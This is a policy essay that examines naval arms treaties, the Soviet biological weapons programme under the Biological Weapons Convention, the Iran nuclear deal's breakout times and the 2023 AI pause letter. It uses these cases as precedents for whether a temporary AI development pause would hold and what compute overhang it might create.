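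The Depression first reduced warship building and then increased it. Under President Hoover, Congress authorised no new warships. Roosevelt then put $238 million of relief money into 32 ships, mainly to create jobs, since supporters believed that about 85% of a warship's cost went to labour. In 1934 Congress authorised building the navy up to the treaty limits, though Roosevelt stressed in his *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill* (1934) that the law did not fund any ships.

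Some of this rearmament was overdue replacement of old ships. Walsh had warned in 1930 that all but 16 of the navy's destroyers and 17 of its submarines would be over age by the end of 1936, and many of the ships of the mid-1930s replaced them. The treaties may have contributed indirectly to this backlog. Both Walsh and the 1938 article say that American politicians deliberately stayed below the limits to set an example, which they might not have done without a treaty. The case is stronger for battleships, because the holiday forbade replacing them, but the largest battleship orders still came with the war in Europe.

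Aircraft improved enormously during the building holiday, and American officers learned to use carriers, partly because the treaty had left them few bases in the western Pacific. When funding came in 1940, the United States therefore built a different and more powerful navy than the one it had given up in 1922. A paused AI developer would probably use its overhang even without a war.

### Whether the treaties were worth having

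Dingman writes that historians now generally agree the treaties improved relations and reduced military spending, though naval officers went on competing. The savings must have been large, because the three main navies gave up dozens of planned capital ships. It is harder to know how much the treaties improved relations, since good relations may also have helped sustain the treaties. The limits did nothing to stop Japan when it turned to conquest in the 1930s.

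Critics think the treaties weakened the countries that took them seriously. The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. Walsh thought every other great power had an advantage over the United States when the treaties expired, because the others had built up to their treaty limits.

American choices explain most of this. The ban on fortifying Guam ended in 1936, yet in February 1939 the House of Representatives voted 205 to 168 against spending even $5 million on its harbour. Still, a limit does favour a country that builds up to it over one that stays below it in the hope of setting an example, and Japan gained from that for years.

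Japan gained much less by leaving. Hamaguchi had warned in 1930 that Japan could not win an arms race, and he was right. The American expansion act of July 1940 alone raised the US Navy's authorised strength by about 70%. The Yamato-class battleships took money that Japan could have spent on protecting its merchant ships from submarines. Many Japanese concluded after the war that the treaties had served their country well. In the repeated game, governments know their own interests, but the admirals who ended this treaty badly misjudged Japan's.

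The case that the treaties left a country unprepared is stronger for Britain than for the United States. Britain had planned for the end of the limits but had not kept enough of the industry it would need. Many of its armour and gun makers had closed or shrunk because there were almost no battleships to build, and in 1938 the navy had to order armour plate from Czechoslovakia.

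## The Soviet biological weapons programme under a treaty that banned it

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of weapons that spread disease. It opened for signature in April 1972, took effect in March 1975 and now has 189 parties. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty but broke it from the first day, and the banned programme continued in Russia into 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Anyone estimating how often treaties collapse from their formal dates would still count the convention as a success, because it has been in force for more than fifty years.

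### A ban without inspectors

Britain had already given up its biological weapons programme when President Nixon ended the American one in November 1969, before there was a treaty. Britain proposed a ban that would also have covered research and allowed on-site inspections. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Americans and the Soviets removed both provisions while negotiating the final text. The treaty therefore let countries study dangerous germs and gave nobody the right to check why. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

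The Soviet programme began in 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty, its leaders approved a massive expansion that would use genetic engineering. Much of the work went to a new organisation called Biopreparat. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Biopreparat looked like part of the civilian biotechnology industry but reported to a directorate of the military's General Staff.

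The whole programme employed 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the facilities were stand-by plants, which together could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to. The Soviets had therefore kept a banned stockpile and also prepared for a large breakout.

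### Why the Soviets cheated

The military archives are closed, so historians depend heavily on scientists who worked in the programme but did not make its decisions. These scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had told them the United States was still developing biological weapons in secret. Soviet officials visited a former American weapons site in August 1972, while the Americans were converting it for cancer research, and their leader complained that the visit was superficial. One theory in Moscow was that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies. The Soviet Union hid its own weapons work in a similar way, through Biopreparat, which may have made the theory easier to believe.

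American intelligence had encouraged this suspicion. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret American programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think the deception may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The deception never appears in Soviet leadership papers from 1986 to 1992, but those were written 15 years or more after the decision. The failure of Soviet intelligence to find an American programme in two decades of searching is more telling. A sincere mistake might explain why the Soviets started cheating, but it doesn't explain well why they continued.

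Some of the programme's supporters had other motives. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money to help Soviet biology catch up with the West. He supposedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Generals hoped to surprise the United States in a nuclear war, or to offset China's much larger population. Zilinskas also lists the high chance of keeping the programme secret as a reason for the decision. Inspections could have lowered that chance, though the 1972 visit suggests that they would have done little to reassure the Soviets about the Americans.

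### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, but it can kill people who breathe in its spores. On 2 April 1979, spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people. Somebody had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. At least 66 people died.

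Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Posters warned people not to eat uninspected meat, and officials burned it at checkpoints on the roads into the city. Police shot stray dogs, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. In 1988 two Soviet doctors presented the official account in the United States, where several scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible but wanted more evidence. Meselson had been asking for permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk, and he got there in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

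In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) used gravestones, pathologists' notes, family interviews and a government list of people whose relatives were due compensation in place of the missing records. They identified 77 patients, including 11 survivors, and had enough information to map 66 of them. Sixty had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about 4 km south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Farther out, animals had died in six villages along the same line, the most distant 50 km away.

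Five of the patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on 2 April. Weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and very rarely during the rest of the month. Bad meat could not explain why the cases lined up with the wind that day.

Secrecy probably increased the number of deaths. Victims most often fell ill nine or ten days after exposure, so an immediate warning would have given doctors about a week to hand out antibiotics. Doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April, and the case list shows that at least 14 people had died by 10 April. The military took little or no part in the medical response. Only the staff of Compound 19 could have given the warning, but nobody has established how soon they realised what had happened.

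The Soviet programme was already secret and dangerous before the treaty, so its record only partly supports the common argument that bans drive dangerous work into secret and less safe places. In 1937 one of its scientists unknowingly infected himself with plague and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two other people, and all three died. In 1971 a field test caused a smallpox outbreak that killed three people. The public did not learn about the outbreak until 2002.

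The ban increased the secrecy. Zilinskas says the Soviets classified the biological programme more highly than their nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. After the Sverdlovsk accident, telling the truth would also have meant admitting that they had broken the treaty. The developers of a secret AI system would have the same reason to hide an accident from the people best able to contain it. A ban that most countries obey still reduces the number of places where accidents can happen. Whether that makes people safer overall depends on how much harm the remaining secret projects can do, and for AI near the critical level, a single project might do enough harm to outweigh the ban's benefit.

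### How the programme came to light

American agencies blamed the military laboratory for the Sverdlovsk outbreak soon after reports of it reached the West in 1980, but they knew little about the wider programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas describing American intelligence from the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. His account was detailed enough to persuade the British and American leaders to confront Moscow.

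By then the treaty had been in force for more than 14 years. In the repeated game, when cheating goes undetected for 14 years, complying is the better choice only if a government values next year at least 95% as much as this year, even with the smaller of the two prizes for cheating (T = 5). The Soviets also had little reason to fear a renewed race, because the United States did not want to rebuild weapons it had given up as militarily useless.

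British and American leaders and officials raised the programme with the Soviets as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg says the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. Western governments needed Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and could see he was losing control of his country, which limited how hard they could press him.

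In 1992 a second defector, Biopreparat's deputy director Kanatjan Alibekov, confirmed that the Soviets had deceived Western visitors. Under American pressure, Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted that year that the programme had existed and had continued until March. In May Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the 1979 outbreak, said the KGB had admitted that military work caused it. He promised to shut the programme down but left the same military officials in charge. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has gone back to denying that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme.

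### Why the visits failed

The British microbiologist David Kelly took part in every visit that followed Pasechnik's defection. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) describes how British and American experts inspected four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Long negotiations over the conditions had given the Soviets time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute, the hosts closed off laboratories on the pretext of quarantine. At another, technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them.

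The Soviets demanded visits in return. In December 1991 their team toured four American sites and saw derelict bunkers and equipment from before 1969, which they cited as proof that the United States had a mothballed weapons capability.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement that allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Western teams visited only four Russian sites under it, in late 1993 and early 1994. Two of these shared their grounds with other suspicious organisations, which the Russians would let the teams inspect only if they gave up a visit elsewhere. Russia never opened its military laboratories, the centre of the programme, and its account of past work fell well short of what the other two governments expected. The process ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister that the Americans never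 answered. According to Leitenberg, the three main military sites have stayed closed to outsiders.

The visits did achieve something. They confirmed Pasechnik's account of the places he had described, and some of the equipment at one institute was gone by the second visit. But the inspectors relied on defectors to tell them what to look for, because Russia never provided a full declaration for them to check. They also found little unambiguous evidence, since the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. AI inspectors would face a similar problem with research, though large data centres are easier to find.

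### The protocol of 2001

In 1995 the treaty's members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and regular visits. By July 2001 they had a compromise text, but the United States rejected it on 25 July. More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part had been ready to work from it, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*.

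The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave the reasons in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). Inspectors can monitor the chemical industry because relatively few plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and those plants are easy to recognise. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could work on weapons, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors would therefore see a small and nearly random sample, mostly in the countries least likely to cheat. Inspections would also risk exposing the secrets of companies and defence laboratories.

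Mahley's point about numbers is strong, and the experience in Russia supports it, but it does not show that weak inspections are worse than none. At the hearing that produced Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), the former ambassador James Leonard argued that even an imperfect protocol would make the United States safer. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the decision to reject it "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments".

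American interests also played a part. Two of the sites that Russian inspectors visited in 1994 belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which let them in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the industry's angry reaction contributed to the American rejection seven years later. The US government also had secrets to protect. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites diplomats who said it had left some of its defensive research out of its annual declarations. The talks might have failed even without the American rejection, because some other countries wanted the deal to end export controls on biotechnology.

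That December, less than two hours before a review conference was due to end, the United States proposed abolishing the negotiating group. The conference then adjourned for almost a year. In 2022 the treaty's members set up a new working group that may discuss verification and legally binding measures, according to Dando and Whitby (2024), who did not expect rapid progress.

### Whether the treaty was worth having

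The United States and Britain had already given up their biological weapons before the treaty. It made those decisions harder to reverse and extended the ban to nearly every other country. Critics therefore overstate their case when they say the treaty disarmed only the countries that obeyed it, as do defenders who credit it with ending the openly declared programmes. On the day he rejected the protocol, Mahley told reporters that the ban still bound all the treaty's members, then 143, according to USINFO (2001).

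The ban also meant that the Soviets could not use their weapons to deter anyone without admitting that they had broken it. It gave Britain and the United States legal grounds for demanding that Moscow shut the programme down. But the ban did not stop the programme, which had tens of thousands of staff, and it is hard to argue that the Soviet effort would have been much larger without a treaty.

The more serious criticism is that the treaty made the West complacent. Zilinskas thinks NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for a biological attack. But the treaty allows vaccines and other defences, so the West could have prepared without breaking it.

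The treaty was probably worth having, mainly because the countries that obeyed it gave up little. They still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn, 2012) concludes that the expensive Soviet research "added nothing to the country's security". A government that obeyed an AI treaty while its rival cheated for 14 years could lose far more.

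## The Iran nuclear deal and the time it bought

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for the lifting of sanctions. The main limits were to last 10 or 15 years. Unlike the biological weapons treaty, the deal included thorough inspections. The inspectors reported that Iran was complying, but the deal collapsed because the United States elected a president who opposed it.

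The American negotiators built the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, around Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb. That amount is usually taken as 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The negotiators' instructions were to raise breakout time to a year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Breakout time does not include building the bomb itself, which former American officials thought might take Iran another year.

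### How the caps bought a year

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that fuels a nuclear explosion. Most power plants need 3 to 5%, and a bomb normally needs about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas, and the same machines can make fuel for either purpose. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If F kilograms of feed become P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, and f, p and w are their shares of uranium-235, the work is:

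P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x/(1 − x))

Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does roughly 0.9 units of enrichment work a year. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of them, which together could do about 4,550 units a year. This table gives rough figures for making 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium, ignoring breakdowns and the time needed to rearrange the machines.

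| Starting material | Work needed (units) | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 4,800 | 13 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 1,300 | 3.5 months |
| Enriched to 20% | 260 | 3 weeks |
| Enriched to 60% | 55 | Less than a week |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the start, when nearly all the material is the wrong isotope. A limit on centrifuges alone would therefore have achieved little if Iran could have kept a large stock of partly enriched uranium. The deal also capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stockpile at 300 kg of gas, which contains 202 kg of uranium. A bomb would take about 750 kg of uranium at that level, so Iran would have had to make most of its material from natural uranium. The work would have taken about ten months, plus the time to rearrange the centrifuges, which is close to the official estimate of a year.

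Before the deal, Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for several bombs and was running about twice as many centrifuges as the deal allowed. The same calculation gives a little under two months for Iran to enrich enough uranium for one bomb at that point. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* estimated two to three months. Negotiators could have reached one year with other limits, such as a larger stockpile and fewer centrifuges.

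### What inspectors could see

A long breakout time is useful only if somebody notices the breakout. Inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, could visit the enrichment plant at Natanz and the former one at Fordow every day. They spent around 3,000 days a year in the field in Iran, twice as many as in 2013, and had about 2,000 tamper-proof seals on material and equipment, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA knows more about Iran thanks to JCPOA*. Inspectors would probably have noticed a breakout at the declared plants within days or weeks, leaving most of the year for a response.

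A secret plant would have needed a supply of uranium and centrifuges, so the deal provided for surveillance of uranium mills for 25 years and of the workshops that made centrifuge parts for 20. It also set up a special channel for approving sensitive imports. Inspectors could ask to visit suspicious sites anywhere in the country, but Iran could stall a request for up to 24 days. Trump (2018), in *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, complained that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites. This was a gap, mainly for weapons design work, which can fit in an ordinary laboratory. Hiding a whole chain of mines, mills and centrifuge halls would have been much harder.

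### Withdrawal after an election

President Obama never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and it would almost certainly have failed there. While negotiators were still working on the text, Scott Walker, a likely Republican candidate, promised to leave it on his first day as president. Obama told NPR (2015) that he was confident any future president would know enough about foreign policy to respect such agreements. Much of the risk of collapse therefore came at a known date, the next election, rather than being spread evenly over the years as in the simple model with a constant collapse rate.

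Donald Trump took office in January 2017 and announced the American withdrawal from the deal on 8 May 2018. The next day, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* (2018) confirmed that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments. American intelligence gave a similar assessment in January 2019.

Senate approval might not have saved the deal, since President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved. But a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so the deal could have become a treaty only with support from both parties.

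Leaving was also easy. The Iran deal required no notice, unlike the naval treaties, which Japan could leave only after giving two years' notice. Iran had to get rid of most of its enriched uranium and remove about two thirds of its centrifuges before it received sanctions relief. The United States had only suspended its sanctions, and Trump ordered their return the day he announced the withdrawal. This made the deal lopsided if either side might leave, because Iran had to dismantle equipment while the United States only had to sign waivers. Iran did keep the spare centrifuges in storage, though, and could reinstall them.

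### From a year to less than two weeks

Iran kept to the limits for another year, while European governments tried and mostly failed to protect its trade from American sanctions. From May 2019 it broke the limits in steps, notifying the IAEA in advance. By June 2020 it was enriching to 4.5% and held more than five times the permitted amount of uranium. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson, Arms Control Association, 2020) argues that Iran took these open, reversible steps to press for sanctions relief rather than to rush to build a bomb.

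That resembles the milder penalty in the repeated game, but it didn't work. The Trump administration added sanctions, and after Iran's best-known nuclear scientist was assassinated in November 2020, the Iranian parliament ordered much larger breaches. Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and stopped the deal's extra inspections in February. In April, two days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran announced that it would enrich to 60%, a level with no practical civilian use.

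The estimates below rest on different assumptions, but the differences are far too small to explain the trend. Albright and Burkhard calculated the 2020 figure in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (2020). A senior Pentagon official gave Congress the 2023 figure, as Hansler reported for CNN. The last figure comes from the Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025).

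| Date | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| April 2015, before the deal | 2–3 months |
| 2018, when the United States left | About 12 months |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months |
| Early 2023 | About 12 days |
| Late 2024 | Less than two weeks, for five or six bombs |

President Biden tried to restore the deal, but the talks stalled in 2022. One obstacle was Iran's demand for a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, which Biden had no power to give.

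Breakout estimates measure how quickly a country could act, not whether it has decided to build a bomb. In late 2024, when Iran's breakout time was short, American intelligence agencies still judged that it was not building one. Governments that treat the estimates as forecasts may attack a country that is still undecided.

### The strikes, the sanctions and the position in late 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran had declared another plant at Isfahan the day before the attack, and inspectors had planned to visit it the day the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They still haven't seen it and don't know exactly where it is.

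UN sanctions returned that September through a procedure called snapback. Once a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote but couldn't veto the sanctions' return, whereas under the biological weapons treaty a Soviet veto would have blocked a complaint. The United States had tried to use snapback in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, less than two months before the snapback provision was due to expire. By then Iran had already lost most of the trade the deal had promised, so it had little left to lose if the sanctions returned.

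The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In June, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). American strikes resumed in July, and the 60 days for negotiating a final agreement ran out on 17 August, as Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026) reported. On 12 November, Trump said the United States did not need a deal.

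Nobody outside Iran can now give a reliable breakout time. The IAEA has been unable to verify the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further, according to Aaj TV's *US intelligence*. The agency thinks about half was in tunnels at Isfahan, and in November it reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). As the first table shows, uranium at 60% needs so little further enrichment that a small secret plant might be able to finish it. Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while Trump is threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities.

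*Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*, by FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, argues that the strikes set Iran back more than diplomacy ever did, at least temporarily. Iran has no enrichment plant known to be operating, which the deal never achieved. But *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reports that American intelligence agencies estimated the time Iran would need to build a weapon at nine months before the June 2025 strikes and at a year afterward. The war of 2026 did not change that estimate. These figures cover building the whole weapon, so they aren't directly comparable with breakout times. Still, a gain of three months is small, and the strikes also ended the inspections that would show whether it was real.

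### What outlasted the deal

The deal's collapse did not erase the time already gained. Breakout time stayed at about a year from January 2016, when the caps took effect, until Iran's first breaches in 2019. It probably stayed above the pre-deal level of two or three months until around the end of 2020.

Physical changes that were hard to reverse also lasted. Iran had been building a reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium, the other material for a bomb. Under the deal it removed the reactor's core and filled it with concrete. In early 2025, nearly seven years after the American withdrawal, Iran was still following the safer design. By contrast, within a few years it had replaced the uranium it had given up.

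Inspectors' knowledge lasted less well. They had learned a great deal about Iran's workshops, machines and materials, but after February 2021 they lost track of newly made centrifuges and now cannot rule out a hidden supply. The ordinary inspections that Iran owes as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty continued until the strikes, so the IAEA knows roughly how much uranium enriched to 60% is missing. What inspectors learn can also help an attacker choose targets. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports Iran's insistence that nobody misuse information about its programme. A state whose sites were bombed after it opened them to inspectors has a strong reason to be less open next time.

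Iran's experience with more advanced centrifuges is the hardest change to reverse. The deal allowed limited research on them but barred Iran for ten years from using them to produce enriched uranium. After 2019 Iran installed thousands, and its engineers learned to build and run them at scale. Even if Iran dismantled the machines, its engineers would still know how to make them. Iran's breakout time under the 2015 caps would therefore be less than a year today. A breakout time for AI would also shrink as developers learned more.

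### Whether the deal only postponed the problem

Critics objected from the beginning that the limits would expire. The cap on centrifuges was due to start loosening in January 2026, and the caps on enrichment level and stockpile were due to end in 2031. Obama himself told NPR that breakout time could shrink almost to zero by years 13 to 15. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) used Iran's confidential plans for the later years to estimate a breakout time of four months by year 13. In the critics' view, Iran only had to wait, and it would end up with more money, better centrifuges and permission to use them. The Trump White House said in 2018 that the deal was "at best delaying" Iran's ability to pursue a bomb.

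Defenders of the deal reply that the loss came years before any of those dates. Breakout time was about a year when the United States left and had fallen to 12 days by early 2023, when the deal would still have required a year. Even the institute's four months would have been ten times as long as 12 days. This reply seems right for the period up to 2026. Iran also bears some blame, because enriching to 60% went well beyond matching the American breach, but it would probably not have enriched that far under a working deal.

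The critics have a stronger case about the 2030s. Obama described the deal as "purchasing" time. He hoped that Iran might become less hostile, and expected that, if it did not, a later president would know more about its programme and have the same military options. A longer agreement could also have followed. The American withdrawal cut the planned decade of one-year breakout to a little over three years, which was too short to find out whether any of this would work. In return for the deal's limits, Iran had received sanctions relief, and Trump said it had spent some of the money on missiles and armed groups abroad. By withdrawing, the United States chose to get three years in exchange for that relief instead of ten, which was a much worse bargain.

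North Korea is the more worrying precedent. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted eight years, during which two larger reactors that could have made plutonium for dozens of bombs a year decayed beyond use. But North Korea was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, and the power reactors fell far behind schedule. After the new Bush administration confronted North Korea in 2002, the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in October 2006. It could start extracting plutonium within months of the freeze ending because it had kept about 8,000 spent fuel rods in storage, with enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. Iran needed years to rebuild its stock of enriched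 uranium because it had sent most of it abroad.

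## The 2023 call for a six-month AI pause, and the fear of a jump when it ended

The best-known call for an AI pause was a March 2023 open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for at least six months. No pause followed, but the letter started a debate in which critics laid out the main objections to temporary pauses, above all that AI might advance suddenly when one ended.

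### What the letter asked for

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a halt to training anything more powerful. The signers wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all main developers, and they wanted governments to impose one if developers did not act quickly. They cited limits on human cloning and on experiments that make germs more dangerous as precedents. They also quoted OpenAI's remark that it might "at some point" be important to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and said that point had come.

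During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The rules were supposed to make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a high standard to meet in six months. The signers also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm.

Fortune (2023) reported that by 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also supported the Future of Life Institute. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. No government imposed a moratorium, and Musk announced an AI company of his own that July.

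The proposal was narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) explains that it did not cover all AI research or systems already on the market. Later that year the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a debate on pausing AI and could find nobody to defend the six-month version, according to *Pause For Thought*, a review of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Most people expected developers to need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. They had signed the letter as a compromise between other plans:

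- A surgical pause would begin just before AI became dangerous and last slightly less than the lead over less careful rivals. If China were two years behind, the West would pause for almost two years.
- A regulatory pause would last until governments had an agency able to test powerful models.
- A total stop would last as long as governments could enforce it, perhaps a few decades.

### How an overhang builds up

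Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years and restrict nothing else. The best models stay as they are, but factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better training methods through small experiments. When the ban ends, a developer can put two years' worth of new chips and methods into a single run. The new model might skip several levels of capability that researchers would otherwise have had time to study. The unused chips and methods are the overhang. They resemble the spent fuel rods that let North Korea restart its plutonium programme within months.

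In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Josh You estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. After two more years at that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would be about six times as high (2.5 × 2.5).

The largest possible training run depends on the total stock of chips, not on sales, but if sales grow steadily for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in the latest year. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts the average since 2022 at about 3.3 times a year. Six times is therefore a reasonable figure for the stock too, though perhaps a little low.

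Better methods multiply the effect. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as in the estimate that Carlsmith cites, each chip can do the work of eight after two years. A developer using the same share of the world's chips could then carry out a training run equivalent to one with 50 times (6.25 × 8) the computing power of its last.

The table shows how that figure changes if governments limit chips or research as well. It assumes that nobody retires old chips.

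| During a two-year halt in large training runs | Growth in chip stock | Gain from better methods | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales keep growing, research continues | 6.25× | 8× | 50× |
| Chip sales stay at today's rate, research continues | 2.8× | 8× | 23× |
| Chip sales keep growing, research runs at half speed | 6.25× | 2.8× | 18× |
| Chip sales stay at today's rate, research runs at half speed | 2.8× | 2.8× | 8× |
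| No new chips, no new methods | 1× | 1× | None |

In this example, the stock of AI chips would still nearly triple in two years if sales were frozen at today's rate. Sales have grown so fast that all existing chips amount to only about 13 months of current sales.

A 50-fold increase in effective computing power does not make a model 50 times as capable. GPT-4 probably took more than 50 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3, released in 2020, and it also used better methods. At today's rates, a six-month pause would allow only about a 2.7-fold jump. Chip sales were growing faster in 2023, but overhang was still a weak objection to the six-month pause the letter proposed.

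Chip sales may not keep growing this fast. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, blame November's $3 trillion market crash on doubts about whether AI can earn back what companies are spending on it. They cite a forecast from the advisory firm Gartner that infrastructure spending will total $7 trillion through 2030, against $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If sales growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, sales would be only about 2.3 times as high after two years.

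A ban on training would also remove one reason to buy chips, though probably not the main one. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for running AI models is growing much faster than the capacity to run them. Companies would therefore have good reason to keep buying chips during a pause and use them to serve customers. A developer that wanted those chips for a giant training run would have to stop using them for paying customers.

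Existing models would become more useful even during a pause in training. Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than raw computing power. Two more years at that rate would let people run about 21 times as many agents without training any new models.

### Whether developers would catch up

At most, a jump would bring AI to where it would have been without a pause. The danger is that it would get there too suddenly for researchers and governments to adjust.

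AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. After a two-year pause, developers might immediately reach the level they would have reached without it, or they might resume at their old pace and stay two years behind. The truth is probably somewhere in between. The faster a company that pauses alone can catch up, the more of its lead it keeps, but the bigger the jump it causes. Critics who warn of both a big jump and a large lost lead therefore partly contradict themselves.

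Developers can't skip every step they miss during a pause. A very large training run goes better if the same team has recently done one a tenth of the size, because engineers learn from what breaks. Each model also brings in revenue for the next one, attracts staff and investors, and produces data on how people use it. A pause interrupts all of this. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay drafted in August 2023, adds that a pause would reduce investment in nearly everything AI progress needs, including chip factories, software tools and training for new researchers. Many of the missed steps depend on earlier ones, so completing them after the pause could take nearly as long as it would have without one.

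The same essay proposes comparing how long developers take to catch up after a pause with how long the same progress would have taken without one. Suppose it would take two years without a pause to get from today's models to dangerous ones. If developers also need two years after a pause, researchers lose no time with the models in between and gain the whole length of the pause. If developers need only three months, researchers lose 21 months with those models, which may be the most valuable months for safety work. The essay calls such a fast catch-up unlikely. That argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because AI systems that do research could shorten some of the steps.

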